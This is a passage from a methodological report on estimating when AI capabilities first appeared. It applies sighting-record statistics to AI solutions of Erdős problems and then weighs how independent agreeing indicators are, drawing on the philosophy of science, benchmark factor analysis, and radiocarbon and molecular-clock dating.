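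By then another solution was public. Barreto had used GPT-5.2 Pro to find an argument for #728 and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, to turn it into a computer-checked proof. The Decoder gives 4 January as the date of the first AI solution that Tao confirmed. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains that the proof of 4 January answered only one reading of a vaguely worded problem, and that the complete solution followed on 6 January. AI systems then solved #729 on 10 January and #401 on 11 January, but all three solutions are variations on a single argument, so they should count as one sighting.

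Epidemiologists have a similar rule. Roberts and colleagues counted days with cases instead of individual cases, because they couldn't tell whether two cases on the same day were related. Applying both rules to the Erdős problems leaves six sightings with usable dates:

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | #652 and #1051, by Aletheia |
| 6 January 2026 | #728, followed by #729 and #401, with GPT-5.2 Pro |
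| About 20 April 2026 | #1196, with GPT-5.4 Pro |
| 20 May 2026 | Unit-distance problem, by an unreleased OpenAI model |
| 21 May 2026 | Nine problems, by Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus |
| 1 August 2026 | Three problems, by Astra before its release |

The April date is a guess based on a May report in Physics World that the solution to #1196 and the unit-distance result had come within the past month. The nine problems are from The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress*, and the August results are from Quanta Magazine. The list dates the December run to the last possible day.

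The six sightings cover 235 days. The table shows what they imply, and how the answer changes if someone treats the record differently.

| Method and treatment | Estimated arrival | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Strauss–Sadler, six sightings | 23 October 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
| Optimal linear estimation, six sightings | 27 September 2025 | 21 November 2024 |
| Strauss–Sadler, with the October claim included | 28 August 2025 | 10 April 2025 |
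| Strauss–Sadler, every problem counted separately | 26 November 2025 | 27 October 2025 |
| Strauss–Sadler, without the Aletheia run | 15 November 2025 | 20 May 2025 |

The last row is a small test of the method. Someone who knew nothing of DeepMind's work would have started from the first public sighting on 6 January and estimated an arrival in mid-November, with a bound in May. The Aletheia run falls between the estimate and the sighting, as it should. This supports the method only mildly, since any date in the previous seven months would have been inside the bound.

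Counting every problem separately does the most harm. It turns six sightings into nineteen and shrinks the distance to the bound from six months to six weeks, although the extra problems add almost no information about the date.

The misidentified October claim has a smaller effect, but the Solow–Smith test would not have caught it. If the claim dates from mid-October, it precedes the Aletheia run by 55 days, and *p* is about 0.75. An early sighting would have to date from November 2023 or before for *p* to fall below 0.05. The test can pick out a sighting with an unusual date, but someone still has to read the proof and search the literature to check the claim itself.

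The list of six is incomplete. If all 57 problems on the wiki were separate, sound sightings, the bound would fall less than two weeks before the first sighting. They are certainly not all separate, but nobody has worked out how many groups they form.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The first assumption is that sightings happen at random. The website *Erdős problems in the AI era* tracks when Bloom's database marks a problem as resolved, by a person or by AI. From October 2025 to September 2026, the monthly totals ranged from 3 to 28 and averaged 14. If the changes came independently at a constant rate, the variance would also be about 14, but it is 84. Some of the excess arises because the dates are those of database updates, and one person may enter many results in a day. Even so, the solutions evidently come in bursts, so any count of separate sightings is too high.

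Search effort has been even less steady. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, between five and six a month. The October claim then drew attention to the website, and Scientific American reports that AI tools helped move about 100 problems from open to solved over the following months, mostly by finding old papers. Barreto and his friend Liam Price began trying batches of problems in December, the same month as DeepMind's run. The first sightings therefore came almost as soon as people began to search seriously.

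The lack of reported solutions before December would be informative only if many people had tried and failed. In January, The Decoder cited a database of attempts in which AI succeeded only 1–2% of the time. At 1.5%, it takes about 200 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. The attempts also had to be well prompted. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they led it to believe that the problem was easier than it was. Earlier users who described a problem as unsolved may have got less from the model than it was capable of.

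To see how much this matters, suppose people made 100 serious attempts a month from December 2025 and 10 a month before that. Measured in attempts instead of days, the six sightings span about 770 attempts, and the Strauss–Sadler bound falls about 630 attempts before the first sighting. At 10 a month, those 630 attempts take 63 months. The bound therefore moves from May 2025 to September 2020, when GPT-3 was new, which is so early that it no longer rules out any plausible date.

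A growth model works better here because it separates effort from ability. DeepMind made two large searches with a known number of problems. Aletheia completely solved 2 of 700 (0.3%) in December, and AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 (2.5%) in results published in May. If the success rate grew exponentially between them, it doubled about every 52 days. A search of the 700 problems would then have reached the threshold of one complete solution on average in mid-October 2025, one doubling before the Aletheia run.

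The estimate doesn't count a lack of attempts as a lack of ability, but it is fragile. The two systems differed in more than ability, and the second search covered only problems already written in a formal language. Counting Aletheia's three partial solutions as successes would make growth look slower and move the date to May 2025.

The assumption of one underlying process is the hardest to defend. The six sightings come from six different AI systems, and the problems vary greatly in difficulty. Feng and colleagues' experts thought that none of Aletheia's five new results deserved a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The mathematician Tim Gowers said he would have recommended the unit-distance proof to one of the field's leading journals without hesitation. If the threshold is a result of that quality, the first five months of the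 record don't count, the latest possible date becomes 20 May 2026, and there are too few later sightings of the same standard to extrapolate from.

People can avoid much of this by choosing the problems and setting the amount of effort in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which Bloom co-wrote, gave AI systems 68 open problems chosen for their mathematical interest, with a budget of $300 per problem and a computer check of every solution. Only the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, solved any, with a success rate of 3%. The study provides a count of both failures and successes for this threshold, which neither the wiki nor the news reports do.

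The older models' failures are still weak evidence. With one attempt at each of the 68 problems, a model with a true success rate of 1% would solve none of them about half the time. Even a model as good as Astra would solve none about one time in eight.

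## When do agreeing indicators count as separate evidence?

The record of AI solutions to Erdős problems is one kind of evidence, but many capabilities leave several kinds, such as a benchmark, a deployment trace and an expert's notes. If all three point to the same month, that month seems well established unless they could all be wrong for the same reason, in which case their agreement means little.

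### The argument from agreement

The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell called such agreement the *consilience of inductions*. One of his examples was Newton's law of gravitation, which Newton inferred from the motions of the planets and the Moon. The law also explained a slow wobble in the Earth's axis, which had seemed unrelated.

Philosophers now more often discuss Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga 2009) lists five very different ways of measuring it, including methods based on the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, radioactive decay and X-ray diffraction. The methods give consistent results. The physicist Jean Perrin used agreement of this kind to argue that atoms are real, because the agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence if they weren't.

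Hans Reichenbach turned this reasoning into a general principle in *The Direction of Time* (1956). When two things happen together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, they probably have a common cause. For example, if two lamps in a room go out at the same moment, a blown fuse is more likely than two bulbs failing at once.

Several indicators may give the same date because the capability arrived then, or because one mistake affected them all. Agreement alone can't distinguish the two, so it is good evidence for the date only if a shared mistake is unlikely.

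The philosopher Alison Wylie (2016), in *Legacy Data, Radiocarbon Dating and Robustness Reasoning*, compares good archaeological reasoning to a cable rather than a chain. A chain fails if any link does, but a cable can hold even if some of its strands are weak, as long as they don't all break together. To avoid failing together, the lines of evidence must have reached us through separate physical processes, and their interpretation must not depend on the same doubtful assumptions.

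It can be hard to know whether indicators meet these conditions. For example, radiocarbon dating estimates when a plant or animal died from how much of its radioactive carbon has decayed, and researchers check the method against tree rings. Sunspots could link the two, even though weather doesn't affect the rate of decay. They change the amount of radioactive carbon in the air, and they can also affect the climate, which affects how trees grow. Researchers had to investigate this link before they could treat the tree rings as a separate check.

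### What independence is worth

Two indicators are *independent* if, given the true arrival date, an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. The value of a third or fourth indicator depends heavily on whether it is independent of the others.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI had met a threshold by a certain month, which is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Three indicators then suggest that it had. Each favours arrival fourfold, meaning that it is four times as likely to appear if the capability had arrived as if it hadn't. If they are independent, the odds multiply:

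1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 94%. If the third indicator only repeats the second, as a news story about a benchmark result does, its factor of four drops out and the probability is 80%. If all three indicators come from one test, the probability is 50%.

This multiplication requires the indicators to be independent both if the capability had arrived and if it hadn't, as Stegenga and Menon explain in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (2017). They use an invented murder to show what can go wrong. Half of the suspects live in La Jolla. Of these, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each feature among the other suspects. The murderer has both. Either clue alone raises the chance that the murderer lives in La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the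 two clues together lower the chance to 33%. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived, but it is a good reason not to multiply the odds automatically.

A similar calculation works for dates. Suppose that *n* indicators each give a date with a typical error of three months, and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Averaging the dates then reduces the error only as much as a smaller number of independent indicators would:

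effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The typical error of the average is three months divided by the square root of this number. The table compares independent errors with errors correlated at 0.6.

| Indicators | Error if independent | Effective number at ρ = 0.6 | Error at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 months | 1.0 | 3.0 months |
| 2 | 2.1 months | 1.3 | 2.7 months |
| 5 | 1.3 months | 1.5 | 2.5 months |
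| 20 | 0.7 months | 1.6 | 2.4 months |
| No limit | 0 | 1.7 | 2.3 months |

Each indicator's error has a part that all the indicators share and a part of its own, and ρ is the shared part's proportion of the variance. Averaging reduces the separate parts but not the shared one. Adding a sixth indicator of the same kind to these five would reduce the average's error by less than a day. Adding one that was equally uncertain but fully independent would reduce it from 2.5 months to 1.9, if it were weighted properly.

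Shared errors also make the dates look more reliable than they are. With ρ at 0.6, the five dates would typically scatter by only 1.9 months around their average. An error estimate based on this scatter alone would be less than a month, about a third of the true figure. Nobody has measured ρ for AI indicators, so 0.6 is only an illustration, but zero is almost certainly too low.

### Objections to the argument

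Stegenga accepts that Perrin's argument was convincing and that scientists should use several methods where they can. But he objects that philosophers expect too much from agreement and that scientists seldom find it.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure independence. Two methods may use different equipment but the same theory, or the reverse, and it isn't clear which difference matters more. Scientists often calibrate a new technique against an old one. If they adjust the new technique until the results match, the match is no longer much evidence for either.

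Observations can also agree on something false. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists believed they had discovered a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with light microscopes and electron microscopes, after preparing the samples in several ways, and later researchers purified it. Most biologists now think preparing the bacteria created it. Stegenga and Menon call this *pseudorobustness*, because the observations seemed varied but depended on a shared technique.

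A conclusion can be correct even if the evidence for it shares a weak point. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues used six kinds of test to argue that a substance able to change the inherited features of bacteria was DNA. Critics replied that all six tests used the same purified samples, which could have contained up to 5% protein undetected. This meant the tests were not six separate pieces of evidence, though Avery's conclusion was correct.

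The strength of a conclusion drawn from agreeing indicators also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. Some philosophers think that arguments from agreement neglect this. If the odds that a capability has arrived start at 1 to 100, three independent indicators raise the probability only to 39%, even when each is four times as likely to appear if the capability has arrived as if it has not.

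The objection Stegenga considers most serious is that real evidence usually conflicts. His main example is how influenza spreads. Doctors thought it spread by contact and large droplets, because outbreaks stayed local and hospital staff rarely caught it unless they had cared closely for a patient. Virologists thought it could also spread through the air, citing mathematical models, experiments on prisoners who breathed the virus through filters, and a case in which a passenger infected others on a grounded aeroplane. British officials choosing masks for hospital staff appealed to the "balance of evidence" without explaining how they had weighed the evidence.

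The different methods may not even be evidence about the same question. A model of how far droplets travel and a nurse's experience on a ward can be compared only by making further assumptions, which may themselves be doubtful. Stegenga concludes that when methods disagree, an appeal to agreement is "worse than useless", because using several methods caused the problem.

### Replies

Wylie accepts that agreement can mislead, but thinks researchers can do a lot to prevent this. She sets five conditions. Each line of evidence must be credible by itself. The traces must come from the event in question and reach us by separate routes. Interpretations of the traces must not share assumptions that could produce artificial agreement. Researchers must have a better reason for any calibration than that it makes the results match. When the results differ, researchers must examine every line of evidence,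 including the one they trust most.

On this view conflict is useful, because it can expose an error that nobody would have found by examining one method alone. Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, also replies to Stegenga, arguing from clinical research that agreement is important as a goal of inquiry. A researcher who wants two methods to agree has a reason to find out why when they don't.

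Staley, in *Robust evidence and secure evidence claims*, separates the strength of evidence from its security. A second method can provide backup if an assumption behind the first is false. For example, if METR's estimates of how long its tasks take people were badly wrong, a date based on commits would be unaffected. This backup is worth having even if the second indicator adds little to the probability that the date is right when the assumptions behind both indicators hold.

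Stegenga is right that no general formula can measure how different two methods are. But dating a capability is easier than explaining influenza in one respect. Once people have fixed the threshold, every indicator yields a date, and other sciences already have tests for conflicting dates. His worry about comparing unlike evidence applies mainly when people haven't fixed the threshold. A benchmark for ten-minute tasks and a survey about whole jobs may yield the same month, but only by accident, because they concern different capabilities.

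### Can one source be better than two?

Seven years before Stegenga's paper, Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, defined independence precisely and calculated how it affects the strength of evidence. Under their definition, which is close to the one used here, two instruments are independent if, once we know whether the thing they test for is present, a report from one doesn't change the chance of a positive report from the other.

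In one model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives random results. In one example, a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and the effect it predicts occurs 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one randomly gives a positive result 20% of the time.

One positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis to 65%. A second positive result raises it to 77% if it comes from a different instrument, but to 80% if it comes from the same one. The repeated result raises it more because a random instrument would give two positives in a row only 4% of the time, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument works.

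This looks like a serious problem for anyone who values independence, but it arises only when people have little trust in the instruments to begin with. If *r* is the chance that an instrument is reliable and *a* is the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive result, two instruments are better than one whenever

(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) < 1/2

This is always true if each instrument is at least as likely as not to be reliable.

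The assumption of randomness also doesn't fit most AI indicators. If the answers to a benchmark have leaked, a model will score too high on every run, so repeating the test doesn't reveal the problem. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, instead assume that an unreliable source is consistently biased in one direction. With Bovens and Hartmann's numbers, a second positive result from the same source then leaves the probability at 65%, while one from a different source still raises it to 77%.

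Under that assumption, using sources that can fail separately always helps. However, Claveau and Grenier found that testing *different* predictions of a hypothesis doesn't always help more than testing the same one twice, even when the sources are probably reliable. They conclude that the value of varied evidence is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Osimani and Landes's *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* allows for both bias and random error, and finds considerably fewer exceptions.

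Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive result can lower the probability of a hypothesis. This happens when both results test weak predictions and come from one source that people already doubt and that tends to give positive results anyway. A commentator who has called every new model a breakthrough may be such a source, because the same praise for another ability is mostly evidence about the commentator.

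### Twelve benchmarks and one main factor

Benchmarks are probably the indicators that people most often count separately. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested how much separate information they contain, using a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. The data are from 6 July 2026 and include twelve benchmarks, four of which resemble paid work. Only 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve. (A configuration is a model at one setting, such as a particular level of reasoning effort.)

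Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. Release date explained about half of the variation in this factor, so Zhu subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark's scores and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

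Before the analysis, Zhu predicted a fall of at least 15 percentage points. The actual fall was 14.9, so the prediction failed, but only because Zhu counted each configuration separately. Using one configuration per base model, which left 89 models, the fall was 24.1 points and the prediction succeeded. The main estimate is also too uncertain to show whether the prediction held, because its 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. Zhu acknowledges that the 15-point threshold came from a misreading of an earlier study but kept it, which is better than changing it after seeing the result.

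The 74.5% figure does not measure how far the benchmarks duplicate one another. Zhu calculated it from an analysis with three factors, although the standard rules supported only one. With one factor, the share would be 100% by definition.

Zhu tried to predict models' scores on each of the four work benchmarks from their scores on the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain disappeared when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, though these predicted less well overall. One general measure captures most of the information these benchmarks provide about a model, and the rest is real but much harder to identify.

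In the formula for the effective number, ρ is the correlation between the benchmarks' *errors*, not their scores. Scores correlate partly because some models really are better than others at many things. It would therefore be a mistake to use 0.79, the average correlation between scores on two of Zhu's benchmarks, which would make twelve benchmarks count as 1.2. Nobody can calculate the correlation between errors from a leaderboard without knowing the models' true abilities.

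The results matter more for deciding which capabilities a group of benchmarks can date. Suppose we want to date when AI could first do a company's bookkeeping, and scores on physics, long documents and instruction following all jump in the same month. The jump is good evidence that a generally stronger model came out, but much weaker evidence about bookkeeping. Adding a fourth general benchmark would hardly strengthen the evidence about bookkeeping.

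### Series that rise together

Any two series that move steadily in the same direction will correlate, even if they have nothing to do with each other. In 1926, the statistician Udny Yule showed that from 1866 to 1911, the death rate in England and Wales had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of marriages held in the Church of England. Both were falling, and neither caused the other.

If a straight-line trend accounts for 90% of the variation in each of two rising series and the rest is unrelated noise, their correlation is 0.9. Nearly every measure of AI has risen over the past few years, including scores, commits, papers and spending. As Zhu points out, benchmarks that rise together may measure one capability or several that improve at the same time. The close fit between the joined benchmark scale and METR's time horizons is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since both rise with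 each generation of models.

A better test is to remove the trend from each series and compare what is left. If models that are unusually good for their release date on one measure are also unusually good on the other, the two measures probably share more than a trend over time. For records of use, researchers can check whether growth rates change in the same month, but a product launch can cause a shared change without any change in ability.

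### Where AI indicators get the same error

Most of the shared errors in dating AI capabilities come from a few places. The examples are all cases from earlier in the report.

| Shared source | How it affects the dates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same model release | Every public indicator is late by the time the model spent inside the company | GPT-4 finished training at least six and a half months before its launch |
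| The same company announcement | One loose claim appears in many places | The October 2025 claim that GPT-5 had solved open Erdős problems |
| The same test items | An easy or leaked set makes every result on it too early | Half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's 2018 translation test were originally English |
| The same harness | A poor setup makes every model tested with it look worse | ARC-AGI-3's official harness discarded models' private reasoning |
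| Experts who read the benchmarks | Their estimates have the same delay as the scores | The 2026 forecasting panel started from METR's last published time horizon |
| Experts who read one another | One opinion returns as several | Two outlets placed Greg Brockman's remark about AGI on different occasions |

Model releases are the hardest to account for, because almost everything outsiders can observe starts on the same day. Evaluators test the model, programmers try it and journalists write about it. These people may work separately, so their agreement is good evidence that outsiders could first use the capability around then, but it is no evidence about whether the company had it six months earlier.

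Zhu's data have several of these problems. One company ran all twelve benchmarks with the same harness, which makes the models easier to compare, but a fault in the harness could affect the scores on all twelve. Two of the benchmarks are versions of Terminal-Bench, and two more belong to another family. Some of the models differ only in their reasoning settings.

Indicators of different kinds usually share fewer sources of error. METR's dates could be wrong because of its estimates of human working time, while a count of commits could be too low because an archive missed some repositories. Neither error would affect the other indicator. If you already have two benchmarks, a record of use therefore usually adds more evidence than a third benchmark would, even if the record is somewhat less precise.

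### Tracing each indicator to its source

Before counting indicators, a researcher has to find out where each one came from. The following procedure adapts Wylie's conditions to AI:

1. Write down the threshold, and remove any indicator that concerns a different one.
2. Follow each date back to an original observation, with a named model, a task, a day and a person or record that can vouch for it. Remove the indicator if there is no such observation.
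3. Merge all indicators that lead back to the same observation.
4. For each remaining pair, list what they share, such as a model release, test questions, a harness, human baselines or an announcement. If a fault in any of these would move both dates in the same direction, put the two in one group.
5. Find out whether anyone adjusted one indicator to match another. If so, put those in one group too.
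6. Count the groups, and publish the list so that others can group the indicators differently.

Archaeologists normally remove weak evidence before comparing dates. At the Childers site in the Ohio Valley, Michael Shott rejected a third of the radiocarbon samples because they might have been contaminated or had poor records of where they came from. He then used the remaining dates to judge how long people had lived there.

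The fourth step needs some judgement, because any two indicators share something. Stegenga and Menon point out that two microscopes may both depend on the theory of light, but this does no harm because the theory is so well established. Likewise, two records of AI use may both depend on GitHub's clock, which is a problem only if there is some reason to think the clock was wrong.

Four documents seem to support a date of about September 2022 for GPT-4 reaching one threshold, a near-perfect score on the multiple-choice part of a biology exam. Zee News and GeekWire both describe the meeting at which Bill Gates saw the model succeed. OpenAI's system card gives August 2022 as the end of the model's training, and Brockman remembered the same month in his Stratechery interview.

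The two news stories both rely on Gates's recollection, so they count as one indicator. The system card and the interview both come from OpenAI, and neither is about the exam. They show that a suitable model existed by September, which makes Gates's account more believable, but they are not further sightings. If the starting odds for September are 1 to 4, counting four independent indicators that each multiply the odds by four gives 98% confidence. Counting only the one sighting gives 50%, which the training date raises somewhat.

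A fifth article about the meeting would add no evidence, but OpenAI could add a lot by running the August 2022 version of the model on biology questions that teachers wrote after its training ended. The result would not depend on Gates's memory or on whether the company had kept the original questions out of the training data.

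## What do other sciences do when their dating methods disagree?

Indicators from separate sources can still give different dates. The differences may come from ordinary error, a faulty indicator, or indicators that date different events. Archaeologists face this problem whenever they date several things from one place, and they have a standard test for it.

### Could the dates belong to one event?

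Graeme Ward and Susan Wilson published the test in 1978 for radiocarbon dates, but it works for any dates with known errors. It starts by averaging the dates, with each date's weight equal to one over its squared error, so that precise dates count for more. It then adds up how far the dates lie from that average, relative to their errors:

*T* = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *m*)²/σᵢ²

Here *x*ᵢ is a date, σᵢ is its error and *m* is the weighted average. If all the dates belong to one event, and the errors are independent and about the right size, *T* should be close to the number of dates minus one. It would then have a 5% chance of exceeding 3.84 with two dates, 5.99 with three and 9.49 with five.

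Suppose three indicators date an AI capability to month 6 ± 2, month 11 ± 1 and month 14 ± 3. Their weights are 1/4, 1 and 1/9, so the weighted average is month 10.3. The three terms of *T* are 4.68, 0.45 and 1.50, which add up to about 6.6. That is above the 5% limit of 5.99, so the dates disagree too much to average.

Testing the dates in pairs helps locate the conflict. Months 11 and 14 are compatible (*T* = 0.9), but month 6 conflicts with both (*T* = 5.0 and 4.9). If the month 6 date came from staff who saw an unreleased model and the other two came from public use, they probably date different events. Month 6 would then be an internal date, and the other two would average to a public date of about month 11.3.

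The result depends on accurate error estimates. If the first indicator's true error is three months instead of two, *T* falls to 3.7 and the dates pass the test. Large errors also make the test easy to pass. Two dates with errors of six months each would have to be nearly seventeen months apart to fail, so passing doesn't prove that they belong to one event. Shared errors, which push dates in the same direction, also make the test easier to pass.

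Real dates can fail the test much more clearly. Oxford Archaeology's *A30BOD C14 archive report* gives two dates from the inner and outer ditches of a roundhouse at Lower Trenoweth in Cornwall. *T* was 154.8 against a limit of 3.8, so the dates were about twelve standard errors apart. The archaeologists concluded that the two samples differed in age.

Even dates from a single object can fail the test. *The Minoan Thera eruption predates Pharaoh Ahmose* (Bruins and van der Plicht, 2025) reports five radiocarbon dates from a mudbrick stamped with the name of the Egyptian king Ahmose. By the formula above, their *T* is 11.4, which exceeds the limit of 9.49. The brickmakers had added fresh straw to Nile mud that already contained older plant remains, so most of the samples mixed material of different ages.

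The most precise of the five dates was the most misleading. Its uncertainty was only 20 years, but the sample was mostly mud. The brick probably dates from the 22nd year of Ahmose's reign, and the result was at least 61 years older than any date historians have proposed for that year. Bruins and van der Plicht preferred the date from one clean piece of straw, although its uncertainty was 60 years. An AI benchmark with narrow error bars can mislead in the same way if it measures the wrong ability.

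### Adding what we already know

When dates belong to different events, archaeologists often know which event came first. For example, if one grave cuts into another, the damaged grave is older. *Bayesian chronological modelling* combines such knowledge with the measured dates. Historic England's *Bayesian Chronological Modelling* calls this knowledge "prior beliefs", a mathematical statement of how archaeologists understand the site. Bronk Ramsey (2009) points out in *Bayesian Analysis of Radiocarbon Dates* that the usual way of converting a single radiocarbon date to calendar years is already a simple use of Bayesian statistics.

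The rule is that

probability of a set of true dates ∝ prior probability of those dates × probability of the measurements if those dates are true

A known order enters through the prior, because any set of dates in the wrong order gets a probability of zero.

A company usually finishes training an AI model before releasing it, and wide adoption comes after the release. Suppose that staff recollections put the end of training at month 9 ± 3, the company released the model at exactly month 10, and usage records put wide adoption at month 11 ± 2. Much of the range for training falls after the release, and some of the range for wide adoption falls before it. Ruling out those parts makes both estimates more precise without new measurements, changing the end of training to 7.2 ± 2.0 and wide adoption to 12.0 ± 1.4.

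Stronger assumptions narrow the dates further, but they can also be wrong. If the company always tests a model for at least three months before release, the estimated end of training moves to 5.2 ± 1.5. But if it released this model after only one month of testing, that estimate is too early and its error range is too narrow. The order of events also depends on how "released" is defined. Members of the public were using GPT-4 in Bing about five weeks before OpenAI announced it, so "released" in a dating model like this should mean the first public access.

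The dating model would include the capability's arrival as a separate date, no later than the first reliable observation of it. Setting this date equal to the end of training would be a mistake, because some AI models could meet a threshold only after someone built a better harness.

Bayesian models can also allow for bad dates. Archaeologists often start by giving each date a 5% chance of being an *outlier*, meaning that it has little or no connection with the event. Suppose the other evidence points to month 7 ± 1, and a new report gives month 2 ± 1. If an outlier could fall anywhere in a two-year period, the chance that the report is an outlier rises from 5% to about 80%. A report only two months from the other evidence would have a 2% chance of being an outlier. The model averages over the possibilities that the date is good and that it is an outlier, so a suspicious date has less influence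 without anyone having to delete it.

### Thera and the changing calibration curve

One of the longest-running conflicts between dating methods is over the volcanic eruption that buried the town of Akrotiri on the Greek island of Thera, now usually called Santorini. Archaeologists traditionally dated the eruption to about 1500 BCE by linking Aegean finds to Egypt, where written records give the order of the kings. Since the 1980s, radiocarbon dating has mostly given an earlier date.

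The radiocarbon measurements themselves agree well. Bruins and van der Plicht selected 13 dates on charred seeds from Akrotiri, ranging from 3400 ± 31 to 3315 ± 31 radiocarbon years before the present. The dates pass Ward and Wilson's test, with *T* at 10.7, well below the limit of 21.0. Their average is 3344 ± 8.

Radiocarbon years differ from calendar years because the amount of radioactive carbon in the air varies. Researchers convert between them with a calibration curve built from measurements of tree rings of known age. One analysis used the curve released in 1998 and dated the eruption to between 1663 and 1599 BCE. Another used the 2020 curve, which includes hundreds of new measurements, and dated it to between 1609 and 1560 BCE. The newer curve accounts for a shift of roughly 40 years.

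The curve is also nearly flat from about 1620 to 1540 BCE, so plants that died decades apart can have the same radiocarbon age. Charlotte Pearson and colleagues had this problem when they dated an olive shrub that the eruption had buried on a neighbouring island. In *Olive shrub buried on Therasia supports a mid-16th century BCE date* (2023), they concluded that the shrub made a mid-sixteenth-century BCE date more probable.

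Manning (2024), in *Problems of Dating Spread on Radiocarbon Calibration Curve Plateaus*, objected that their model used too little of what they knew. The model included the order of growth, from the inside of each branch to the outside, but on a flat stretch of the curve the estimated dates for a short sequence tend to spread across the whole stretch. One shoot was 8 millimetres thick and had between three and ten growth bands, so it was at most a few years old. The model nevertheless put a median of 35 years between the shoot's inner and outer parts.

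Manning's model gave each sequence an explicit start and end, allowed for how the wood grows, and assumed that the eruption killed all the branches at about the same time. It dated the eruption to the late seventeenth or early sixteenth century BCE, most likely about 1608. This seems the better analysis, because a shoot that thin can't have grown for 35 years. It also shows that knowing the order of events can barely improve an estimate, or even make it worse, if the model allows impossible gaps between them.

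Pearson and colleagues traced an eruption in 1628 BCE to Aniakchak II in Alaska, according to the University of Arizona's *Researchers home in on Thera volcano eruption date*. Researchers had long connected that eruption with Thera, and its exact date had seemed to provide an outside check on when Thera erupted.

Bruins and van der Plicht avoided the calibration curve by comparing the radiocarbon age of Ahmose's mudbrick directly with that of the Akrotiri seeds, and concluded that the eruption came before his reign. The clean straw from the brick, at 3230 ± 60, doesn't quite establish this alone, since comparing it with the seeds gives *T* of 3.5, below the 3.84 needed for a significant difference. Averaging the straw with the two other samples richest in carbon gives 3276 ± 27 and raises *T* to 5.8, which is significant. Those two samples probably make the brick look too old, and so closer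 in age to the eruption, so the real gap may be larger.

| Evidence | Date of the eruption |
|---|---|
| Traditional links with Egypt | About 1500 BCE |
| Radiocarbon with the 1998 curve | 1663–1599 BCE |
| Radiocarbon with the 2020 curve | 1609–1560 BCE |
| Olive shrub, as Pearson and colleagues read it | Mid-sixteenth century BCE more probable |
| Manning's 2024 models | 1618–1584 BCE at the widest |
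| Skeleton from western Turkey | About 1500 BCE |

The two sides now disagree by around 50 years, down from more than a century a couple of decades ago, according to *Thera, the Aegean, Egypt, the Hyksos and Anatolia*. *Second Intermediate Period date for the Thera (Santorini) eruption and historical implications* reports that a few scholars still argue for about 1525 BCE, but objects that this date is well outside the 95% range from radiocarbon.

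In August 2026, a skeleton reopened the argument about the date of the Santorini eruption. HuffPost's *Μυστήριο 3.500 ετών στη Σαντορίνη*, which draws on a report in The Times, describes a boy of 15 or 16 who apparently died in the eruption's tsunami on the coast of western Turkey. Radiocarbon dating puts his death at about 1500 BCE, and no earlier than the last decades of the sixteenth century BCE. The study is still under review, and its researchers say they need to do more work, according to Newsit's *Ηφαίστειο Σαντορίνης*.

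This is direct evidence if the boy really died in that tsunami. However, Bruins and van der Plicht list five dates on animal bones from the eruption's tsunami debris in Crete, which average 3351 ± 17 radiocarbon years, almost the same as the Akrotiri seeds. One new date shouldn't yet outweigh all of these, so the most likely date of the eruption is still around 1600 BCE. But the skeleton is a good reason to re-examine how researchers connected each sample with the eruption.

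### Flowering plants and molecular clocks

Researchers studying the Thera eruption are all trying to date the same event, but the two methods biologists use for the origin of flowering plants date different events.

A *molecular clock* uses the differences that build up in DNA after two lineages separate. If the lineages differ at a share *d* of the positions compared, and each changes at a rate *r*, they separated about

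*t* = *d*/(2*r*)

years ago. For example, a difference of 10% and a rate of 0.025% per million years give 200 million years. At a rate of 0.035%, the answer would be 143 million. Real studies also correct for positions that changed more than once and let the rate vary between lineages.

The oldest widely accepted fossils of flowering plants are pollen grains about 135 million years old. *Constraining uncertainty in the timescale of angiosperm evolution and the veracity of a Cretaceous Terrestrial Revolution* (Barba-Montoya et al., 2018) uses a molecular clock to date the origin of the living group to between 256 and 149 million years ago. Even the latest of these dates is 14 million years older than the pollen.

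Some gap is inevitable because the molecular clock dates the first split among the ancestors of today's flowering plants, while the fossils date when such plants had become distinctive and common enough for someone to find and recognise them. This easily explains a gap of 14 million years, but a gap of 120 million is much harder to explain because pollen preserves well and geologists have studied plenty of it from older rocks.

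The fossils don't settle how long the gap was. In *Fossil data support a pre-Cretaceous origin of flowering plants* (2021), Daniele Silvestro and colleagues modelled the fossil record of each plant family and concluded that several families were older than their first fossils suggest. Graham Budd and colleagues disputed this in a reply, arguing that the fossils fit a later origin followed by rapid spread.

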